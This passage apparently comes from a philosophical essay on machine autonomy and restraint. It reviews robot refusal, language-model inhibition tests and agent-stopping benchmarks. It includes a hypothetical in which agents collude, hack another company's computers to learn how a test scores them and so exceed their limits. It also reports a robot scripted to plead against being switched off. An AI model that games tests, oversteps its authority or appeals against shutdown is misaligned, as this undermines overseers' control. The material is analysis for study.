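### Equal success with different networks

If autonomy depends on how a system controls its actions, two machines could do a task equally well and still differ in autonomy. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, looked for such differences in small simulated agents. Each agent had sensors, motors and up to four internal units, and had to follow a path on which symbols marked the left and right turns. She evolved the agents' networks through mutation and selection over 50,000 or 150,000 generations. She ran 50 simulations in each of three conditions and took one agent from the end of each simulation.

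In the easiest condition, the two symbols always had the same meanings. In the second, the meanings could change between trials, so it helped agents to work out what each symbol currently meant and remember it. The third condition had four symbols with changing meanings. All 50 agents completed every path in the easiest condition, compared with 31 in the second and 16 in the third. Albantakis compared these 97 successful agents on a range of measures that researchers had linked to autonomy.

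One measure, from earlier work by Bertschinger and colleagues, is

*A* = *H*(state | past inputs) − *H*(state | past inputs and own previous state).

*H* is uncertainty in bits, and the expression after each vertical line is what an observer already knows. *A* is high if the agent's present state is hard to predict from what it has recently sensed but easier to predict from its own previous state. *A* was close to 0 bits in the easiest condition and about 1 bit in the other two. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, and in the second condition the question was probably whether a given symbol meant left. Agents in the same condition had almost the same score, so *A* seems to reflect what the task required rather than how each agent did it.

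Other measures did distinguish between the agents. Albantakis calculated a second version of *A* by putting each network into every possible state, including states that never arose on the paths, and testing how it responded. These scores varied considerably within each condition. The agents also differed in how far their internal units, as opposed to their sensors, directly caused their movements. In some agents, two or more internal units influenced each other in a loop. In others, signals between units travelled only one way, although a unit could still feed back into itself. These one-way networks also completed the paths, even though their integrated information, which is meant to capture how far a system forms a single whole, is zero by definition.

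Albantakis concludes that systems with equivalent behaviour can differ widely in autonomy. But her agents, though equally successful, did not all behave alike, because they had evolved different strategies. Two completed the paths in the hardest condition without sensing the turn symbols. Someone who judges autonomy by behaviour could also accept all her figures and say that they describe only wiring. Still, an observer could learn little from an agent's success about how its network produced its movements, and the functional criteria require us to know that.

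Her results do not support the enactivists' position, because none of the agents produced or maintained itself. They also do not directly support the case for disembodied veto control, because the task did not require an agent to stop an action it had begun.

### What would settle the dispute

Part of the dispute is about the definition of autonomy. If autonomy includes self-production, the server agent cannot become autonomous by behaving more carefully, but if it means control over one's actions, the agent's lack of a metabolism is irrelevant. Both sides could use the two dimensions that Froese and colleagues propose and agree that the agent has some behavioural autonomy and no constitutive autonomy.

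They could still disagree about whether having something at stake makes an agent better at restraint. *The Problem of Meaning* predicts that an agent with its own needs or habits would find some things relevant without having to work out what matters from everything it knows. If so, it should be better at recognising when to hold back in situations its designers did not foresee. Researchers could test this by comparing two agents with the same tools and abilities, one that has to look after itself to keep running and one that follows rules its designers supplied.

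Verschure plans to compare an agent that has needs with one that is given rules. He predicts that the two will follow norms equally well in simple tasks, and that the difference will grow as social situations become more complex. But nobody has yet built an agent that meets all his conditions for autonomy. If the agent with needs did better, that would support the view that stakes matter in practice, unless the other agent was simply given poor rules.

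If the agent without needs did just as well, enactivists would have to give up the claim that stakes improve restraint. They could still argue that the agent was not restraining itself for its own sake, because nothing can be good or bad for a machine that does not maintain itself. Neither a comparison of behaviour nor Albantakis's measures could refute that argument, because it depends on what it means for something to matter to an agent.

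## Restraint measured in robots and language-model agents

Nobody has run such a comparison yet, but researchers have measured simpler kinds of restraint in machines. They have built robots that refuse orders, tested language models' inhibition and patience with tasks from psychology, and checked whether agents stop when their own results rule out the next step.

### Robots that refuse and robots that plead

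A robot that obeys every order will walk off a table if someone tells it to. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, gave a small humanoid robot called Nao a way to refuse. They hold that a robot should accept an order only if five conditions are met:

1. It knows how to do what the person wants.
2. It is physically able to do it.
3. It can do it right now, given its other goals.
4. Its social role obliges it to do it.
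5. Doing it would not violate any norm.

The robot's program first checks that the robot knows how to carry out the order. It then considers role and norms to decide whether to adopt the order as a goal. The robot adopts a goal *φ* if

*obliged*(*φ*) and not *permitted*(not *φ*).

A supervisor's order creates an obligation for the robot, although only an administrator can give certain orders. The robot may decline if the action could harm anyone, including itself. Once it adopts a goal, it tries to achieve it and, if it fails, reports why.

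In the demonstration, a person tells the robot to walk forward when it is standing at an edge. The robot adopts the goal and starts its walking script, which uses sonar to check for hazards. The sonar detects no support ahead, so the script fails and the robot explains that it can't walk forward. The program also stores the belief that there is no support ahead, so when the person repeats the order, the robot doesn't adopt the goal and says that walking would be unsafe. When the person promises to catch it, the robot walks.

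Neither refusal is a clear case of a veto. The robot had begun its script when it first refused, but a sensor reading stopped it, much as a red light stops a driver. Its second refusal relied on a representation of the action and its likely effect, but the robot had no action under way to stop.

The robot does better by Hooker's criterion because it gives a reason for refusing, and that reason causes the refusal. When the person's promise removes the reason, the robot obeys. But the designers wrote the safety rule, allowed exceptions to it and crafted the explanations by hand. They describe no check on whether the person could keep the promise. They present the demonstration as a proof of concept, so they give no figures on how often the robot refuses correctly.

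Robots can also object to what people do to them. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, tested how people respond. Each of 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week's activities and playing a game in which the robot asked questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A voice on a loudspeaker then told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged 43 of them not to and said it was scared, but stayed silent with the other 42.

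Thirteen people left the pleading robot on, but only one left the silent robot on. Those who switched the robot off took 10 seconds on average if it had pleaded and 4.7 seconds if it hadn't. Some who left it on said that it didn't want to be switched off or that they felt sorry for it. Others were curious about what it would do next, or worried about doing something wrong.

The researchers also had the robot chat and joke with some participants and behave like a machine with others. This made no significant difference to how many people left it on. People hesitated longest, for 14.4 seconds on average, when a machine-like robot pleaded with them. The researchers suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had formed of the robot. A few very long hesitations may also have raised the average, because the times varied widely.

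The experiment shows that some people take an objection as a sign of a will, although 30 of the 43 switched the robot off anyway. It can't show that the robot had a will, because the researchers had scripted its lines and an experimenter in another room chose when it said them. Even a robot that came up with the plea by itself would not have shown restraint, since it would have been asking someone else to hold back. The study is therefore evidence about which markers of autonomy people respond to, and it shows that a marker can persuade people even when the robot lacks the capacity.

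### Tests of inhibition

Psychologists measure inhibition in people with tasks that encourage a wrong answer. In the Stroop task, a person sees the word "red" printed in blue and has to name the ink colour. Most adults read so automatically that they respond more slowly and make more mistakes than when the word and ink colour match. In the flanker task, the person responds to a symbol in the middle of a row and ignores the symbols on either side. In the go/no-go task, the person presses a button for one signal and does nothing for another.

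Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, adapted these and ten other human tests to text. They gave them to 54 language models whose parameters anyone can download and compared the results with published data on people:

| Test | Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop | Correct when word and colour agree | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Stroop | Correct when word and colour conflict | 92.5% | 55.5% |
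| Flanker | Extra errors when the neighbours conflict | 5.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Go/no-go | Responses on trials that call for none | 21.4% | 25.4% |

The models clearly did worse than people on the Stroop task. When a word's meaning conflicted with its colour, they answered with the word 37.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.2 percent for people. The differences on the flanker and go/no-go tasks were too uncertain to show that models and people really differed. The nine largest models, with at least 27 billion parameters, came much closer to people on the Stroop task and made no wrong responses on go/no-go. The researchers tested no closed commercial models, so we can infer little from the results about the strongest systems.

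*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) also found poor results on a flanker task, in which the middle letter of a string determined the correct response. X and C called for one response, and B and V for another. Models were almost perfect when all the letters called for the same response, but only 40 to 60 percent correct when the outer letters conflicted with the middle one. On the conflicting strings, guessing would give about 50 percent, and always following the outer letters would give zero. The models may therefore have been confused about the task, rather than having understood it and failed to inhibit a response.

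A model can also fail to stop when instructed to. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested six models with instructions to answer without showing any reasoning, and they often wrote some out anyway, more often on open-ended questions than on yes-or-no or multiple-choice ones. Because the instruction came from outside, this was at most a failure of signal-driven inhibition, although it resembles a failure to veto a mental action. The models may also have needed to write out their reasoning to get the answer right, since on open-ended questions there was a trade-off between accuracy and obedience to the instruction.

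### Why reaction-time tests may not transfer

The human tests depend on time pressure. In a stop-signal task from *Testing three models of cognitive stress effects* (2026), participants judged whether digits were odd or even, but had to withhold their answer if a red circle appeared around the digit. The main result was the delay between the digit and the circle, which is informative only because the person has already started to respond when the circle appears.

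A language model that receives the digit and the circle in one message reads both before it starts to answer, so it has no response under way to stop. An experimenter could interrupt a long answer with a message telling the model to stop, but the model does nothing while the program inserts the message. Without a race between going and stopping, the test would measure whether the model obeys the message, not how fast it can stop.

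The text version of go/no-go has a similar problem. A person withholds a response by not moving, but the model has to write either "PRESS" or "WITHHOLD", so it acts in both cases. The larger models' perfect scores show that they can apply a rule about colours, but not that they held back an action they had prepared.

Researchers can look for conflict inside a language model without using reaction times. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a conflict can lower the probability of the right answer even if the model still gives it. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) measured this interference when a prompt gave a word a meaning that conflicted with its usual one. Interference appeared in 71 to 95 percent of observations, depending on the model. It averaged 1.16 in log-probability for opposite meanings and 3.97 for arbitrary ones. If the logarithms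 are natural, a difference of 1 is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. The models the paper lists had only one to two billion parameters. This measure can show that a habitual response influences the model, but not that the model does anything to resist it.

*How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* (2025) points out that people's reaction times and error rates can't isolate the mechanism behind Stroop interference, which could arise at several points between seeing the word and answering. In models, there is also less reason to assume that the tests measure one ability. Hou and colleagues grouped their 13 tasks under headings such as cognitive control and working memory, but these groups did not reliably predict scores better than random groups of the same size. A model that does well on the Stroop task may therefore lack any general capacity for inhibition.

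### Choices between sooner and later rewards

Tests of patience avoid the problem of reaction time because they need only a choice. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models either $1,000 now or between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, the shape psychologists find in people, and the fit was generally better in larger models.

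In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), language models chose between a smaller sum today and a larger one of about 25, 55 or 85 dollars later. A consistent chooser should become more willing to wait as the extra money increases or the delay shortens. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found that the models were unusually patient. They estimated the discounting constant *k* at below 0.005, against about 0.013 for people. With delays in days, someone with a *k* of 0.013 would value 100 dollars in a month at about 72 dollars now, while a model with a *k* of 0.005 would value it at about 87.

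Choosing the later reward did not always make sense. The researchers asked Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, to choose between 20,000 dollars in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month option could meet, the model still chose the ten-year option about half the time, mostly because of where the option appeared in the prompt. Among the 29 other models tested, only leading commercial ones chose sensibly at least 95 percent of the time.

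These experiments bear on self-control only indirectly. Self-control requires a considered judgement and an impulse against it, and a single choice between two sums doesn't show whether a model has either. A model that prefers to wait may have nothing to resist, like the exponential discounter that never wanted the early reward. A better test would have the model state a plan in advance, then check whether it kept to the plan when the smaller reward became available. *Utility Engineering* fitted a discount curve to models' choices, but it always offered the smaller reward immediately, so it couldn't detect a change of mind.

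The models' answers may also reflect prior knowledge of what the experimenter is looking for. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a model's explanation for switching from a sooner payment to a later one, which said the choice reflected a common pattern in which people show "hyperbolic discounting". A person who had read about hyperbolic discounting could give the same explanation, but most participants in such experiments haven't.

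Familiarity with a published test can distort a model's result in either direction. A model that has read about the Stroop effect might reproduce the errors that people make, or recognise the test and avoid them. Its self-control would then look human or superhuman, even if it had inhibited nothing. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their materials may occur in the models' training data and that they did not test for this. Researchers could reduce the problem by disguising the task, for example with the stock codes and shelf labels of an imaginary warehouse in place of colours and words. If the effect disappeared, the model had probably learned about the published test.

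### Stopping when the evidence requires it

An agent in use has to notice for itself that it should stop. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 97 tasks based on industrial quality control. In one kind, an agent has to analyse why the parts a machine makes vary in size. It should first check the gauge that measures them. If the gauge causes more than 30 percent of the variation, or can't distinguish at least five sizes, the measurements are unreliable and the agent should not go on to the next analysis.

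The researchers made matching versions of the tasks, with the same decision but different data. In one version the data passed the check and the agent should continue, while in the other the data failed and the agent should stop or take another route. An agent that always stopped would therefore do as badly as one that never stopped.

The 13 models tested continued correctly 92 percent of the time, but stopped or changed course correctly only 19 percent of the time. Lack of knowledge does not explain all the failures. In 272 of the decisions that called for a change of course, the agent had reported the result of the check correctly. It still took the wrong route in 201 of them, and in 174 of those the failed check appears in its record before the analysis that the check ruled out.

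The 19 percent figure makes the agents look worse than they were, because it counts any forbidden calculation as a failure, even if the agent left the result out of its report. Experts reviewed a sample of 32 failures and found that 17 reports drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended something the evidence had ruled out. In the other 15, the agent had withheld the invalid result or used an acceptable alternative. A careful analyst might also run a calculation out of curiosity and then discard it.

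The agents may have treated every step as required, so the researchers ran the tasks again and told them that a justified stop counted as completing the task. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rose from 23 to 79 percent on decisions to stop or change course, but fell from 82 to 67 percent on decisions to continue. DeepSeek-v4-pro stayed at 23 percent on decisions to stop or change course, and 12 of the 13 models remained below 50 percent.

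In a smaller follow-up, stating the rule about failed checks raised DeepSeek's accuracy on these decisions to 44 percent and hardly affected its decisions to continue. The same rule lowered Astra's accuracy on decisions to continue by 42 points. In one genetics task, agents stopped correctly in four of six cases when the instructions explained what a failed check meant for the analysis, but never when the instructions gave only the numerical thresholds.

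Peng and colleagues call the ability they measure "self-restraint". It is closer to causal control than to resisting temptation, because the matched tasks test whether a result changes what the agent does next, and nothing in them tempts the agent. By that standard, most of the agents had little control over these decisions. Astra's improvement also shows that a failure to stop can reflect how an agent interprets its job, since an agent that was unable to stop would not have improved so much when its instructions changed.

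### Agents that stop in use

Agents also stop while working for real users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including many through its programming agent, Claude Code. Cosmic JS, a software company, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4 percent of its turns, while users interrupted it in 7.1 percent. A caption that MarketNews reprinted gives the sample for this comparison as 500,000 sessions.

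The agent's stops matter more as people watch individual steps less closely. CFA UK, an association of investment professionals, reports from the same study that new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions. Experienced users did so in over 40 percent, though they also interrupted more often.

Few of these stops are clearly vetoes. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, summarizing the study, says that 35 percent of them were to offer a choice between approaches, 21 percent to gather diagnostic information and 13 percent to clarify a vague request. An agent that asks which of two designs the user prefers may not have been about to build either. The figures also omit cases where the agent should have asked but carried on, which was the main failure of the agents in DMAIC-Bench.

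An agent may also stop by ending the whole interaction. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end conversations in its chat products (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). It intended the models to use this only in extreme cases of persistent abuse. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether the models had any moral status, but wanted an easy precaution in case they could have welfare.

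Ending a conversation is closer to a veto than refusing a request is, because the model stops its own activity instead of staying to respond to the next request. However, The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that the models may also end a conversation when a user specifically asks, in which case the model is responding to a signal. The Decoder's reporter tried to provoke the model into ending a conversation and it kept chatting, but one attempt is weak evidence about a feature that Anthropic meant for rare cases.

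### Whether a trained stop is the agent's own

According to Darwin AI, Anthropic trains Claude to stop and ask when it is uncertain. The company also let some models end conversations and decided when they should. One could conclude that this restraint belongs to Anthropic, just as the restraint of an agent that follows a programmer's rule might belong to the programmer.

But people also learn from others when to stop. A hospital teaches a surgeon to count her instruments before she closes a wound. If she stops because one is missing, we say that she stopped, not the hospital. She knows what the count is for, so she would also stop if a colleague's ring had gone missing, although nobody taught her to count rings. And she would carry on if someone found the missing instrument on the floor.

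We could test a trained agent for the same flexibility. Suppose its developers trained it to ask before deleting files. If it also asks before overwriting a file, and stops asking once it knows there is a second copy, it responds to the possible loss and not just to the word "delete". Claude Code's tendency to ask more often on complex tasks is weak evidence of such sensitivity, because complex tasks also tend to have longer instructions, and training could have taught it to ask more when instructions are longer.

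An agent that passes this test meets some of the criteria more easily than others. It has veto control in the functional sense if it stops its own action, however it was trained. It also meets List's condition of causal control if its goal of preventing loss explains the stop. For Mele, it would matter whether the training had bypassed or replaced any values the agent already had. Watson would ask whether the agent judges the loss to be bad, which its behaviour may not show. So a trained stop can be the agent's own, but this is harder to establish if ownership also requires the right reasons or the right history.

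### When agents exceed their limits

An agent can also break a limit that people have set. The agents in DMAIC-Bench often ignored their own results, but Peng and colleagues found no case of an agent gaining access to data that the test withheld. Suppose instead that a company tests how well other agents can carry out cyberattacks and tells each to work alone, but the agents exchange messages, and many break into another company's computers to find out how the test scores them.

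The agents can seem to have a will of their own, because they cooperate in a way nobody approved and attack a company nobody told them to attack. If people judged these agents as the participants in Carro and Lagnado's study judged machines, people would probably hold the agents largely responsible, since the agents chose the means.

Verschure (2026), in *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, gives grounds for the opposite reading, that the agents act as proxies of human agency. He requires an autonomous agent to be "a prime mover rather than a passive transducer", so its goals must come from its own needs. In this example, the scoring matters to the agents only because people set them a scored task, so their goal comes from those people, even if they did not want the result.

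The proxy reading explains the agents' aim better than their conduct. A proxy who votes on behalf of an absent shareholder exceeds her authority if she votes against the shareholder's instructions. The agents would likewise be proxies that had exceeded their authority. Under Verschure's condition, this doesn't make them autonomous, because an agent can choose unauthorised means to a goal that isn't its own. On List's less demanding view, they may still have goals, alternatives and control over what they do.

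The company could repeat the test without a score. If the agents stopped investigating how the test worked, that would support the proxy reading. If they kept investigating and neglected their assigned task, the goal would look more like their own, though training could have produced that too.

An agent that does not join an attack has not necessarily restrained itself. It may have considered joining and decided against it, or it may never have had the opportunity. The veto criterion applies only to an agent that was about to attack and stopped itself.

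A less dramatic failure would be a model that does not reliably keep to what it is authorised to do. Its developers would have evidence that they could not trust it to stay within the limits they had set, but this would be poor evidence for or against self-government. A person who governs herself may break a rule because she thinks it is wrong, and a badly trained dog may ignore one because it has seen a rabbit. We would need to know why the model went beyond its limits to tell which of them it resembles more.

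### One halt, four possible causes

The same uncertainty applies when a machine does hold back. Suppose someone asks the server agent to free some space, and the agent leaves the backup folder alone. A rule in the program around the model or a separate filter that blocks risky commands could explain this. The model might also be imitating cautious text from its training, or it might have represented the loss of the backup as bad for its goals and stopped for that reason. The folder survives in all four cases, and the agent could give the same explanation each time.

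We can distinguish these causes by changing one part of the system and keeping the rest the same:

| Possible cause | What to change | What should happen if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A rule in the surrounding program | Remove the rule | The agent deletes the folder |
| A separate filter | Switch off the filter on a test server | The command goes through |
| Imitation of cautious text | Remove the alarming words but keep the danger | The agent deletes the folder |
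| Control by the agent | Change the model's internal representation of the danger but not the text it reads | The agent deletes the folder |

Developers can easily test for a rule or a filter because both are outside the model. Separating imitation from control is harder. Changing the wording helps, but a model may have learned too many cautious phrases for an experimenter to remove them all. Even if the model recognises the danger from a description that contains none of them, we would still not know whether that recognition caused the halt.

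Researchers therefore need to intervene inside the model. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did this for choices between short-term and long-term options. They located the parts of Qwen3-4B that influenced these choices, then added a pattern of activity to those parts while the model was running. At the most effective setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. Reversing the pattern shifted the model towards short-term answers.

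Their results also show why finding information inside a model isn't enough. They could read the model's preference most accurately at layer 26 but changed its choices most effectively at layers 19 to 22, so a model can evidently represent something at a point where the representation has little influence on what it does. The same parts of the network also carried information unrelated to time, about how reliable a chain of reasoning was. When the researchers made the added pattern too strong, the model's text got worse, so a change in behaviour after a crude intervention could just result from damage.

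They studied one small model and describe the evidence that they changed its preferences as suggestive. Still, the method could be used to test why an agent stopped. If researchers could find where the server agent represents the folder as the only backup, they could weaken that representation without changing the prompt. They would also need to make an equally strong but irrelevant change for comparison. If the agent deleted the folder only when the backup representation was weakened, that representation had helped stop it.

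Such an experiment would show that the halt depended on what the agent represented, but not that it was autonomous, since someone else may have given it the goal of protecting backups. A model that learned caution by imitating careful people may still control its actions as well as they do, if it now responds to every danger they would respond to.

Verschure has proposed a set of tests for machines, the Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy, which includes interventions of this kind and looks for changes inside a system before its behaviour changes. He also holds that withholding an action has a different cause from choosing to do nothing. The server agent could leave the folder alone because it ranked "do nothing" highest, or because it settled on deleting the folder and then withheld the action. If it had not yet written the command, its log would look the same in both cases, and only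 an experiment on its internal workings could show whether it had first settled on deletion and so had something to veto.
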